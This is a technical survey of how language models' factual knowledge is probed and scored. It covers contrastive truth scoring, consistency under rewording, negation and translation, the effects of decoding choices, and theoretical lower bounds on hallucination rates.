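P(True) supplies a claim and measures the probability of a verdict. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, do the reverse. They supply the verdict and measure the probability of the claim. The tester places the claim after "The following statement is factually true:" and records its log-likelihood, then repeats this after "The following statement is factually false:". If $q_1(y)$ and $q_0(y)$ are the probabilities of the claim $y$ after the two announcements, the Contrastive Factual Evidence (CFE) is

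$$\hat E(y)=\log q_1(y)-\log q_0(y)$$

This resembles PMI, except that it compares the claim's scores after two opposite announcements instead of with and without a question or document.

An announcement can help only if the model has learned to treat true and false text differently. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) suggests that a model might learn this because writers tend to be consistently more or less truthful, so inferring whether a source is reliable helps predict its next claim. The paper models this with an artificial training set in which the truth of neighbouring statements is correlated. An explicit label such as "factually false" may provide information the model would otherwise have to infer, although the artificial data doesn't test that.

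Bayes' rule turns the evidence into a probability. Let $\pi$ be the share of all claims in the test that are true. Let $p_1(y)$ be the probability of drawing the claim $y$ from the true claims, and $p_0(y)$ the probability of drawing it from the false ones. Then

$$P(\text{true}\mid y)=\frac{\pi\,p_1(y)}{\pi\,p_1(y)+(1-\pi)\,p_0(y)}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(E(y)+\alpha)}}$$

where $E(y)=\log\frac{p_1(y)}{p_0(y)}$ is the true evidence and $\alpha=\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$ represents the starting odds. Nobody knows $p_1$ and $p_0$, so Srey and colleagues substitute the model's $q_1$ and $q_0$. They call the resulting probability the Contrastive Factual Posterior (CFP). Unless they say otherwise, they assume that half the claims are true, which makes $\alpha$ zero.

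Suppose "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" has a log-likelihood of −12 after the announcement of truth and −14 after the announcement of falsehood. The evidence is the difference, 2, so the claim is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable after the announcement of truth. If the claim is equally likely to be true or false at the start, the formula gives an 88% chance that it is true.

The version that Srey and colleagues tested also averages over five pairs of announcements with different wordings and divides the evidence by the number of tokens in the claim. If the Kampala claim has eight tokens, its evidence falls from 2 to 0.25 and its probability from 88% to 56%. The division stops long claims from getting extreme scores, but it also pulls most scores towards one half, and the result is no longer the probability that Bayes' rule gives.

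### Why shared errors cancel

The model's probabilities are only estimates. Write the error in each log-likelihood as

$$\varepsilon_1=\log q_1-\log p_1,\qquad \varepsilon_0=\log q_0-\log p_0$$

Subtracting gives the error in the evidence:

$$\hat E-E=\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_0$$

Suppose the model overestimates the probability of any sentence containing "Paris", and this adds 3 to both log-likelihoods. Subtracting one from the other cancels the 3 and leaves only the errors that differ between the two announcements. The two scores plausibly share some errors because the same model scores the same words both times.

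Srey and colleagues use this to derive a limit on the calibration error, defined here as the root-mean-square gap between a score and the share of claims with that score that are true. The proof has three steps:

1. Grouping claims by score averages out some of the individual errors, so the calibration error cannot exceed the root-mean-square difference between CFP and the true probability.
2. The curve that turns evidence into probability has a slope of at most 1/4. An error in the evidence therefore becomes an error at most a quarter as large in the probability.
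3. The average squared error in the evidence depends on the means and variances of $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_0$ and on how strongly they vary together.

If the two errors have the same mean, the same standard deviation $s$ and a correlation of $\rho$, and the tester has the right share of true claims, then

$$\text{calibration error}\le\frac{s}{2\sqrt2}\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

With $s=2$, the limit is 0.71 if the errors are uncorrelated, 0.22 if their correlation is 0.9, and 0.07 if it is 0.99. The 0.71 limit is useless because giving every claim 0.5 never produces a calibration error above 0.5. If the means differ or the assumed share is wrong, a more general, larger limit applies.

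The formula does not show how well CFP works in practice, because nobody can measure the errors without knowing $p_1$ and $p_0$. Srey and colleagues acknowledge that whether the errors are shared is an empirical question. The proof is also about evidence that has not been divided by the number of tokens. Division shrinks the evidence as well as the errors, and subtraction does not correct this.

### Results in eight languages

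The test used 48,680 short statements on six topics, including animals, cities and chemical elements. About 6,085 statements appear in each of eight languages, as translations of one another. Srey and colleagues scored them with 12 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. These are the averages over all eight languages for CFP and some of the nine methods they compared it with:

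| Score | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CFP | 0.689 | 0.115 | 0.241 |
| Normalised P(True) | 0.694 | 0.206 | 0.269 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.644 | 0.299 | 0.327 |
| P(True) | 0.591 | 0.339 | 0.379 |
| Maximum sequence probability | 0.567 | 0.129 | 0.264 |

CFP and normalised P(True) discriminate equally well, since the gap of 0.005 between them is smaller than the standard error of about 0.014. CFP has the lowest average ECE. It is also the only method with an average Brier score below 0.25, the score from assigning every claim a probability of 0.5, but the improvement is less than 0.01.

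Most of CFP's advantage over its two component scores comes from subtracting one from the other. The log-likelihood after the announcement of truth has an AUROC of 0.631 by itself, slightly below the 0.644 of the plain negative log-likelihood, and the log-likelihood after the announcement of falsehood has an AUROC of 0.603. Subtracting them raises the AUROC to 0.689 and halves the ECE from 0.29 to 0.145. The Bayes formula then lowers the ECE to 0.115 without changing how the claims rank. Using five pairs of announcements instead of one adds less than 0.02 to the AUROC.

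The averages hide large differences between languages:

| Language | AUROC, CFP | AUROC, normalised P(True) | ECE, CFP | ECE, maximum sequence probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0.778 | 0.744 | 0.158 | 0.123 |
| Spanish | 0.731 | 0.720 | 0.140 | 0.110 |
| French | 0.714 | 0.708 | 0.131 | 0.112 |
| German | 0.708 | 0.707 | 0.121 | 0.110 |
| Italian | 0.701 | 0.709 | 0.123 | 0.115 |
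| Portuguese | 0.697 | 0.697 | 0.123 | 0.117 |
| Thai | 0.601 | 0.628 | 0.064 | 0.171 |
| Hindi | 0.581 | 0.640 | 0.060 | 0.171 |

Maximum sequence probability, a simpler measure of how certain the model's predictions are, has a lower ECE than CFP in six of the eight languages. CFP has the lower average ECE only because of Hindi and Thai, where it barely discriminates. Srey and colleagues attribute part of its low ECE in those two languages to scores clustered around 0.5.

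Results in the other languages support this. Of the eight languages, English has the worst (highest) ECE for CFP, even though CFP separates true claims from false ones best there, and ECE generally falls as AUROC falls. This would be expected if most scores stay near 0.5 in every language. When the ranking is good, claims scored just above 0.5 are mostly true and those just below it are mostly false, so the scores are too cautious. As the ranking gets worse, the share of true claims on either side approaches about half, which is what a score near 0.5 predicts.

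Srey and colleagues fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter Qwen model to match its Hindi evidence to its English evidence, which raised its Hindi AUROC from 0.570 to 0.705.

### Chat formatting and the share of true claims

The near tie between CFP and normalised P(True) is an average of opposite results. These are their AUROCs in the three settings that make up the average:

| Setting | CFP | Normalised P(True) |
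| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model, plain text | 0.736 | 0.782 |
| Instruction-tuned model, plain text | 0.678 | 0.751 |
| Instruction-tuned model, chat format | 0.652 | 0.550 |

Normalised P(True) is clearly better than CFP with plain-text prompts. In the chat format normally used with tuned models, it falls almost to chance, while CFP loses little. Srey and colleagues also tested base models in chat format. They appear to say that their main results leave out tuned models in chat format, but their averages are correct only if they left out base models in chat format.

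The collapse of P(True) in chat format may have more to do with the reply's first word than with factual knowledge. Without normalisation, its ECE in that format is 0.499, close to the 0.5 that would result from scoring every claim zero when half are true. The models probably assigned most of the probability to first words other than the two verdicts. CFP avoids this problem because it scores the claim itself and needs no reply.

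CFP generally discriminated better with larger Qwen models, but it discriminated better with the Gemma 4 model that has four billion parameters than with the one that has 12 billion. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, so these results don't show how well the method works with the most capable current models.

CFP also needs an estimate of how many of the claims are true. Srey and colleagues varied the share of false claims from 10% to 90% while still assuming that half were true. The ECE rose to about 0.4 at the extreme, the same error as giving every claim a probability of 0.5 when nine in ten are true. When they used the correct share, the ECE fell as low as 0.04, and the AUROC stayed the same because the correction moves every claim's evidence by the same amount.

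Most of that improvement can come from the share of claims that are true alone. If nine in ten claims are true, $\alpha$ is 2.2, and the Kampala claim's per-token evidence of 0.25 raises its probability only from 90% to 92%. A tester who gave every claim 90% without consulting a model would also be perfectly calibrated. The tester may not know the share for text from an unfamiliar source, such as a new chatbot's replies, and would have to check some of the claims another way to estimate it.

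## Whether the preference survives rewording, negation and translation

Scoring one sentence per fact shows which candidate the model prefers for that wording, but it may prefer a different candidate when the sentence is reworded. For example, BERT-large correctly ranks Amsterdam first as the place where the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw "was born". But it ranks Madagascar first for the place he "is native to", and Luxembourg first for "Adriaan Pauw is a ____-born person". A test that used only the first sentence would count this fact as known, even though BERT gets it wrong in the other two.

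*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) calls a model consistent if it has the same top candidate for every wording with the same meaning. A consistent answer can still be wrong. In the paper's example, BERT-large names Microsoft as the developer of Yahoo! Messenger in all three wordings shown. A program that always gives the most common answer, whatever the subject, is perfectly consistent, so testers have to measure accuracy separately.

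### Rewording the question

Elazar and colleagues built a benchmark, ParaRel, that adds templates to LAMA's relations. It has 328 templates for 38 relations, with 2 to 20 per relation. Annotators compared a sample with LAMA's originals and agreed that 95.5% were paraphrases. For each relation, the candidates are the correct answers to all its questions, as in BEAR.

The consistency score is the share of pairs of templates that give the same top candidate, for the 31 relations with one correct answer per subject. Counting pairs makes the score fall quickly. With nine templates, roughly the average, there are 36 pairs. If seven templates agree on one answer and the other two agree on a different one, only 22 pairs match, or 61%. BERT-large scored 61.1%:

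| Model | Right with LAMA's wording | Consistency | Right with every wording | Right with at least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base | 45.8% | 58.5% | 27.0% | 63.0% |
| BERT-large | 48.1% | 61.1% | 29.5% | 65.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2% | 56.3% | 22.5% | 60.1% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge (another masked model) | 41.7% | 52.1% | 23.8% | 58.8% |
| Always the most common answer | 23.1% | 100% | 23.1% | 23.2% |

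BERT-large has learned 30% of these facts if it must answer correctly on every template, and 66% if one correct answer is enough. The first standard is strict because a single awkward template can fail a fact, and the second is lenient because the model gets several chances to guess right. Some of the disagreements between templates are not contradictions. Elazar and colleagues' score counts any two different names as a disagreement, including a city and its country, which they don't consider contradictory. Still, BERT-large gave the same answer only 78.7% of the time on templates that share the same syntax and vocabulary and differ in details such as tense.

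An average over many facts can hide this instability. Wiland and colleagues found that models' overall scores on BEAR vary by only about a point between templates. But when they replaced "The capital of [X] is [Y]" with "[Y] has its governmental seat in [X]", BERT-base's accuracy on capitals fell by about 80%, while the Llama 2 models' accuracy did not fall. They suggest that BERT, which was trained mainly on Wikipedia, had seen too few styles of writing. As printed, the second template reverses the country and the city, as in "Kampala has its governmental seat in Uganda". This is probably a misprint, but if BERT was tested on that wording, its low score is less surprising.

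Newer models are also unstable when they write their answers. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models paraphrases of factual and mathematical questions, always taking the most probable output so that chance played no part. The newest models, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3, date from 2025. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than five points, but in up to 47% of paraphrase sets, a model's answers fell into more than one class. Answers to factual questions are classed as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so a switch from a wrong answer to a refusal counts as a change, but a switch between two wrong answers does not. For mathematical questions, each different numerical answer is its own class, so that switch does count. These figures are therefore not comparable with ParaRel's.

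### Adding "not"

A model's answer should change when a question is negated, but not when it is reworded. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) inserted words such as "not" into LAMA's templates and compared each model's ranking of possible words before and after. For the 23 relations where many subjects can share one answer, BERT-large kept the same top word for 45% of the questions, and ELMo, an older model, did so for up to 89%. BERT-large's full rankings on these relations also stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.85.

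BERT completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly". The log-probability of "Plato" was −1.5 after "Platonism is named after" and rose to −0.24 after "Platonism is not named after". BERT handled a few negations correctly, completing "Lexus is owned by" with "Toyota" and "Lexus is not owned by" with "Ferrari".

A shared template could produce similar rankings by itself, so Kassner and Schütze also compared BERT's rankings for questions about different people, such as where Einstein and Newton were born. For most groups of facts, changing the subject altered the rankings more than adding "not" did.

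Kassner and Schütze suspect that negated sentences are too rare in the training text, but their own experiment suggests that rarity is not the whole explanation. They trained a BERT model from scratch on artificial sentences, half of them negated, about 200 subjects and ten pairs of opposites. It learned about 90% of the sentences it saw, but on new ones, such as "x is not bad" after training on "x is good", it was right only 20% of the time.

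These tests are also hard to interpret, because "Birds cannot" has countless true endings. *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* (2024) avoids this by putting the information in the text. After a sentence about someone who likes to do something, the model can complete "She is happy to" with the same verb but should not complete "She isn't happy to" with it. The two versions differ only in the negation, so if the model repeats the verb more often in one than in the other, the tester can attribute the difference to the negation.

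*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) finds the same weakness in newer models. The study gave six open-weight models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and compared the scores of two candidates, one correct with "not" and the other correct without it. The models were right on 92% to 97% of the affirmative prompts but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones, where guessing would score 50%.

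Yet adding "not" moved the scores in the right direction in 95% to 98% of cases. Suppose "frog" leads "mammal" by 4 in log-probability on the affirmative prompt and by 1 on the negated one. "Frog" still ranks first, wrongly, but has lost three-quarters of its lead. Zhou and colleagues traced the remaining lead partly to the network's later layers, which promote words associated with "amphibian" regardless of the "not". When they stopped those layers from drawing on most of the prompt, accuracy on negated prompts rose to 64–69%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best cut-off point for each model.

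Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, tested written answers instead of scoring candidates. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, such as "What is the capital of Spain?", and asked for what is *not* the capital. Eight models repeated the original answer in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did so in about 40% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%. These averages include logic puzzles and, for most models, questions about images. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the rate was 34% for Sonnet 5 and 45% for Luna. The questions are strange enough that a model might treat the "not" as a mistake.

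The six open-weight models in the study repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. Failing a negation test is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the fact. The model may associate Spain with Madrid so strongly that it still favors "Madrid" when the prompt is negated.

### The same question in another language

Translation changes every word but should leave the answer the same. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, compared whole rankings across languages, not just the top candidate. Their measure, RankC, checks how many candidates the two languages share among their top one, top two and so on. For a question with $N$ candidates, it is

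$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j\,\frac{\text{candidates in both top-}j\text{ lists}}{j},\qquad w_j=\frac{e^{N-j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{N-k}}$$

and the final score averages this over all questions. The weights make agreement at the top count most.

Suppose a model ranks the possible original languages of *The Godfather* as Italian, English, Russian when asked in English, and as Italian, Russian, English when asked in Spanish. The two rankings have the same top choice, share one of their top two languages, and share all of their top three, so the overlaps are 1, 1/2 and 1. RankC is the weighted average of these overlaps, which is 0.88 with weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The film's original language is English, so both top answers are wrong, but that does not affect the score.

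Qi and colleagues used 6,792 questions from earlier multilingual versions of LAMA, translated into 17 languages, with about ten candidate answers each. Averaged over all pairs of languages, RankC was 32% for both XLM-RoBERTa and mT5, and 25% for the three-billion-parameter version of BLOOM. Random rankings of ten candidates would score about 16%, so BLOOM was not far above chance. Across BLOOM models from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 21.1% to 27.8%, but RankC rose only from 23.1% to 26.3%.

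Qi and colleagues found that language pairs with more word pieces in common had higher RankC scores. Across 53 languages, the correlations were 0.61 to 0.65 when they measured the overlap on separate text. They conclude that facts may pass between languages largely through shared word pieces. The scoring rule could also contribute to the correlation, because RankC here uses mean log-probabilities per token, which depend on how a tokeniser splits each name. Languages whose names are split alike may therefore share scoring errors.

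An experiment on six statements gives better evidence that some languages do not share a fact. Qi and colleagues edited BLOOM's weights so that, in English, Steve Jobs worked for Microsoft instead of Apple. They then compared the probabilities of the two companies in other languages:

| Language | RankC with English | Apple's share before | Apple's share after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | – | 95% | 19% |
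| Spanish | 52% | 93% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 49% | 99% | 24% |
| Hungarian | 26% | 95% | 81% |
| Greek | 24% | 99% | 91% |

The names had the same tokens in all five languages, so differences in tokenisation can't explain the result. The model already had the right answer in Greek, and changing the English version barely affected that answer. Consistent answers therefore don't show that a model uses one stored fact for both languages.

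RankC is still used, for instance in *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026). Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) applied it to newer models of 8 to 14 billion parameters in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*. On the same kind of question, RankC between English and other languages was 39% to 42%. The models got 58% to 68% of the questions right in English but 36% to 39% in the other languages. On exam questions with four options, RankC was 61% to 76%, but random rankings would score 38% there.

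Liu and colleagues then trained the models to give the same answer probabilities for a question and its translation, without using the correct answers in training. The target is roughly the product of the probabilities in the two languages, rescaled to sum to 100%. If a model gives Rome 80% and Paris 20% in English, but 40% and 60% in Swahili, the products are 0.32 and 0.12, so the target for Rome is 73%. The language with the more confident prediction has more influence, which helps if confident predictions tend to be right. RankC on the LAMA-style questions rose by 12 to 17 points, and accuracy outside English rose by a similar amount.

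Higher accuracy by itself raises consistency, because two correct answers always agree. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) therefore proposes comparing training methods separately on pairs with two correct answers, one or none. The last group is the most informative because it is the only one in which the answers can either match or differ.

Higher consistency in rankings may not carry over to what a model writes. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) compared several training methods on 60,000 facts in 12 languages. Liu and colleagues' method improved consistency most, but the gains did not transfer to free-form answers. Complete agreement isn't always desirable, because the right answer can differ between cultures, as Liu and colleagues note.

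### A missing fact or a shifted score

A model may give different answers to equivalent questions because it has no stable link between the subject and the answer, or because the wording shifts the candidates' scores for unrelated reasons even though the link exists. In ParaRel's tests, BERT-large gave the same answer to 65% of paraphrase pairs for facts it got right with at least one wording, and to 48% for facts it never got right, so missing facts probably explain some of the inconsistency. But about a third of the pairs disagreed even in the first group, which suggests that wording also has an effect.

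Liu and colleagues have evidence that a model can hold facts it does not use in every language. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 390 microeconomics questions, and its accuracy on anatomy questions in languages other than English rose from 46.3% to 50.1%. The training is very unlikely to have taught it anatomy. It may have made facts learned in English easier to use in other languages, though it may also have improved how the model handles multiple-choice questions.

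A more direct control gives two models the same information in different words. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, trained one model on English text and another on a Spanish translation of it, with tokenisers matched for efficiency. They then tested each in its own language on ARC Easy, the school science questions. These are the results for models with one billion parameters:

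| Method | English model | Spanish model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of log-probabilities | 71.6% | 66.3% |
| Mean per token | 65.7% | 57.7% |
| PMI | 61.2% | 56.9% |
| Written answers | 33.1% | 33.2% |

The gap depends on the scoring rule and disappears in written answers, which suggests that much of it comes from wording. The models may still have learned different facts, since the same content may be harder to learn in one language, and translation may lose some of it. Janeiro and colleagues therefore also trained an English model on text translated into Spanish and back, which changes the wording but not the language.

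The ParaEval paper found that replacing only the correct answer with its highest-scoring paraphrase raised accuracy by about 8 points, and takes this as a sign that the model knew the answer but not the benchmark's phrasing. However, choosing the best of several wordings for only one candidate gives it an advantage whether or not it is true. Doing the same for only the wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 12 points. The proposed method is fairer because it scores every candidate by the best of up to six wordings. It reduced the gaps between matched models to less than one point.

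ParaEval varies the answer's wording, but ParaRel's inconsistencies come from the question's. To separate the two explanations there, a tester could score each wording again with a neutral subject, as in the debiasing methods that Youssef and colleagues describe. The following log-probabilities are invented:

| Wording | Kampala, "Uganda" | Nairobi, "Uganda" | Kampala, "the country" | Nairobi, "the country" |
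| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The capital of ... is | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.0 | −5.0 |
| The seat of government of ... is | −4.0 | −3.5 | −8.0 | −5.0 |

When the prompt names Uganda, Kampala scores higher than Nairobi under the first wording but lower under the second. Naming Uganda raises Kampala's score by 5 under the first wording and 4 under the second, while Nairobi's rises by only 2 and 1.5. The link between Uganda and Kampala is stable, and the second wording favours Nairobi for any country. If Nairobi had gained more than Kampala under the second wording, the tester would have reason to doubt that the link is stable.

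This correction is a form of PMI and shares its weaknesses. It also doesn't show whether the model links Uganda and Kampala as country and capital or only because the names often appear together. Youssef and colleagues describe a method that tests this by scoring the correct answer under both the true relation and a false one. If the score for "Kampala" rises as much after "The largest lake in Uganda is" as after "The capital of Uganda is", its high score is weak evidence that the model has learned which city is the capital, even if the score stays high across many paraphrases.

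## What a ranking of answers implies about what the model will say

A true answer can rank first under every wording even if the model seldom writes it. A ranking compares individual answers, but what the model writes also depends on the combined probability of all the wrong answers and on how a program picks tokens.

In an invented example, a model gives the true answer to a question a probability of 0.30 and each of 70 wrong answers 0.01. The true answer is 30 times as probable as any other, so it ranks first in any comparison. Against three of the wrong answers, its share of their combined probability is 0.30/0.33, or 91%. But a program that picks from all the answers at random, in proportion to their probabilities, will pick a wrong one 70% of the time.

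### Choosing the likeliest token

A program can avoid this randomness by always taking the most probable next token, a method called greedy decoding. If every answer in the example is a single token, greedy decoding produces the true one every time.

Greedy decoding can fail to produce the top-ranked answer when answers are longer than one token. Suppose the right answer, "Paris", has a probability of 0.40, "San X" has 0.35 and "San Y" has 0.25. "Paris" ranks first on summed log-likelihood because it is the most likely whole answer. But the two wrong answers share their first token, so "San" has a probability of 0.60 at the first step. Greedy decoding therefore picks "San", then "X", and writes "San X" every time, whereas random sampling would write "Paris" 40% of the time. If all 70 wrong answers in the first example began with the same token, greedy decoding would always be wrong there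 too, even though the true answer is 30 times as likely as each wrong one.

Many programs let users choose a point between these extremes with a setting called temperature. A temperature of 0.5 squares each token's probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the first example, again with single-token answers, the squares are 0.09 for the truth and a total of 0.007 for the wrong answers, so the model would be right 93% of the time. Depending on this setting, the same model can be right in 30%, 93% or 100% of its replies while its ranking stays the same.

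### Answers the model almost never writes

The likelihood of an answer is the probability that random sampling will produce exactly that text. An answer with a probability of 0.001 has about a 10% chance of appearing in 100 samples, and one with a probability of one in a million will almost certainly not appear in a thousand. Likelihood alone therefore can't reveal knowledge that sampling never shows, because an answer with a high likelihood will appear if enough samples are drawn, and a very low likelihood is no evidence that the model has learned the answer.

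Comparing answers can still be informative when the true one is improbable. If it has a probability of one in a million and similar false answers have one in a hundred million, the model has probably learned something related to the fact. A low score can also mean that the model gives another wording of the same answer a higher probability, in which case the fact does appear in its replies. Greedy decoding can leave out even a likely answer, as it does with "Paris".

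### A lower limit on the error rate

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use a model's likelihoods to derive a bound on errors in the text it generates. They divide a finite set of plausible texts into valid ones, $V$, and errors, $E$. The distribution of the training text is $p$, and the model's distribution is $\hat p$. The generation error rate, err, is the total probability that the model gives to errors.

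They then use the model as a classifier, which labels a text valid if its probability is above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of errors. Half of the classifier's test consists of valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution. The other half consists of errors, each equally likely to be drawn. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of the test that the classifier gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then

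$$\text{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta,\qquad \delta=|\hat p(T)-p(T)|$$

where $T$ is the set of texts above the threshold. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration at that one threshold. When the texts are answers to questions, $|V|$ becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question, and $|E|$ becomes the smallest number of wrong ones, in the threshold as well as in the formula.

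The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. An error above the threshold has a probability of more than $1/|E|$ under the model but makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the generation error rate as to the classifier's. The other mistakes are valid texts below the threshold. The share of training text that falls below the threshold is twice these texts' share of the test, and the model puts the same share of its own output there, to within $\delta$. Each valid text there has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so valid texts make up at most $|V|/|E|$ of that output and the rest must be errors.

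Here is the theorem applied to the two invented examples and a variation on the first, assuming that the training text always gives the true answer:

| Case | Classifier's error rate | δ | Lower limit on errors | Errors when sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The answer at 0.30 is true for every question | 0% | 0.70 | none | 70% |
| The answer at 0.30 is true for 30% of questions | 35.5% | 0 | 70% | 90% |
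| "Paris" at 0.40 | 50% | 0 | 50% | 60% |

In the first case the classifier is perfect, yet the model still errs 70% of the time. A perfect classifier puts all the training text above the threshold and all the errors below it, so the error rate can't exceed $\delta$. This guarantees good generation only if $\delta$ is small. A well-calibrated model therefore can't behave as in the first case on every question. Answers that it gives a probability of 0.30 will be true about 30% of the time, as in the second case.

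In the last case, there are only two wrong answers, so the threshold is 1/2. The classifier therefore rejects "Paris" even though it ranks first, whereas a likelihood probe would count it as correct. The theorem uses a single threshold for all texts, much like the scoring of single statements, and its error rate isn't the share of questions on which a false candidate outranks the true one.

### Why the correction should be small

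The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors and that the test questions come from the same distribution as those in training. Neither assumption holds for real models, so Kalai and colleagues expect them to err more often than the limit suggests. The inequality holds for any model, but it is weak unless $\delta$ is small.

They argue that training makes $\delta$ small. Suppose a model gives the texts above the threshold too little probability overall. Multiplying all their probabilities by a number slightly above 1, and rescaling, would then improve the model's predictions of the training text. The size of $\delta$ equals the rate at which this adjustment changes the training loss, the average negative log-likelihood. If the model is flexible enough to allow the adjustment, training should continue it until $\delta$ is close to zero. A small $\delta$ is a modest requirement,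 since even a model that gives every text the same probability meets it.

The argument covers only base models, because further training has other goals. Consistent with this, OpenAI found that the GPT-4 base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became less so after reinforcement learning. The limit also doesn't apply to greedy decoding, which in effect gives one answer a probability of 1. If that answer is often wrong, $\delta$ is large.

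For multiple-choice questions with exactly one right answer, a related theorem needs no calibration term. With $C$ options, the error rate of the model's generated answers is at least $2(1-1/C)$ times the lowest error rate that any classifier of this kind could reach with the same type of model. One example is the trigram model, an old type of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so the model can't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. Its best classifier and its generated text are therefore both wrong half the time.

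### Facts that no pattern predicts

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has never seen a person's birthday can only guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the work published in *Nature*, give a limit for such facts. Let $\text{sr}$ be the share of the $N$ training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. With a probability of at least 99%,

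$$\text{err}\ \ge\ \text{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$, which is 364 for birthdays. The facts seen once aren't necessarily the ones the model gets wrong. Their share is an estimate, due to Alan Turing, of how often a new question will concern something that never appeared in the training data.

Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The second figure is rounded; ignoring $\delta$, the formula gives a minimum of 18% with 100 million training examples and only 8% with a million. This lower bound is nearly the best possible, since they also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is only slightly above $\text{sr}$ when $N$ is large.

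The limit is zero for capitals, which appear many times in training text, and models rarely get them wrong. Book and article references also tend to appear repeatedly, yet models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be worse than a database at storing titles. If so, the singleton rate explains only some factual errors.

### Objections and replies

If calibration forces a model to make errors, giving it up isn't enough to avoid them, as Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation*. They work with an earlier theorem by Kalai and Vempala, in which a model writes statements without a prompt, and measure innovation, the probability that the model gives to statements outside its training data. True statements are rare among all possible ones. If every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, nearly everything new that the model writes is false,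 whether or not it is calibrated. Their limit also doesn't weaken as the training data grows, whereas the earlier one does unless an extra assumption is made.

The assumption about unseen statements is reasonable for birthdays, but it excludes inference. A model that has read that Kampala is in Uganda and that Uganda is in Africa can correctly write that Kampala is in Africa without having seen that statement.

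Guo and Li (2026) argue in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* that hallucination comes from limited memory as well as unseen facts. In their setting, every fact that counts as true was in the training data and the model may decline to answer, but its memory is limited. They prove that when true statements are rare among plausible ones, the model uses the least memory by scoring every true statement highly and letting some false ones score equally high. Keeping the share of false statements that score this high at $\varepsilon$ takes about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits per fact, which is 6.6 bits for 1% and 10 bits for 0.1%. They observed the predicted pattern in small models trained on random strings and in larger ones fine-tuned on book numbers.

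Suppose that in a likelihood probe, 1% of false birthdays score as high as the true one. In a list with three randomly chosen false dates, the true date would rank first without a tie 97% of the time. But among all 364 false dates, an average of 3.6 would tie with it. A model that picked at random among the top-scoring dates would be right only about 27% of the time.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* recommends rewarding models for admitting uncertainty. Another objection, from *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), is that calibration alone doesn't fix errors from a wrong internal picture of the world. The objection to this remedy is fair, but it doesn't affect the theorem, which covers errors from a poor model as well as those from missing facts.

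Kalai and colleagues reject some commentators' conclusion that false answers are inevitable, because a program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never give one. The theorem doesn't rule out such a program, because it is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense. They think false answers persist after further training largely because of tests that score "I don't know" as wrong, which makes guessing the best strategy.

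A model can use repeated sampling to decide when to abstain. In the first invented example, two independent samples agree on the true answer 9% of the time and on the same wrong answer 0.7% of the time. A model that answered only when they agreed would be right 93% of the time, but it would rarely answer. Kalai and colleagues tried a version of this on 4,326 factual questions, with each model judging whether its own two replies were consistent. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% to 14%, and its correct ones from 49% to 42%. For Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from 28% to 9% and correct ones from 71% to 61%. Both models lost far fewer correct answers than the example would suggest, so on most questions they knew, they must have put much more of their probability on the right answer than the model in the example did.

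### Models that reason before answering

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The probability of an answer $a$ to a question $x$ is then an average over all the chains $z$ that the model might write:

$$P(a\mid x)=\sum_z P(z\mid x)\,P(a\mid x,z)$$

Scoring an answer directly after the question measures its probability without any reasoning written before it. The model may almost never omit that reasoning when it generates text on its own.

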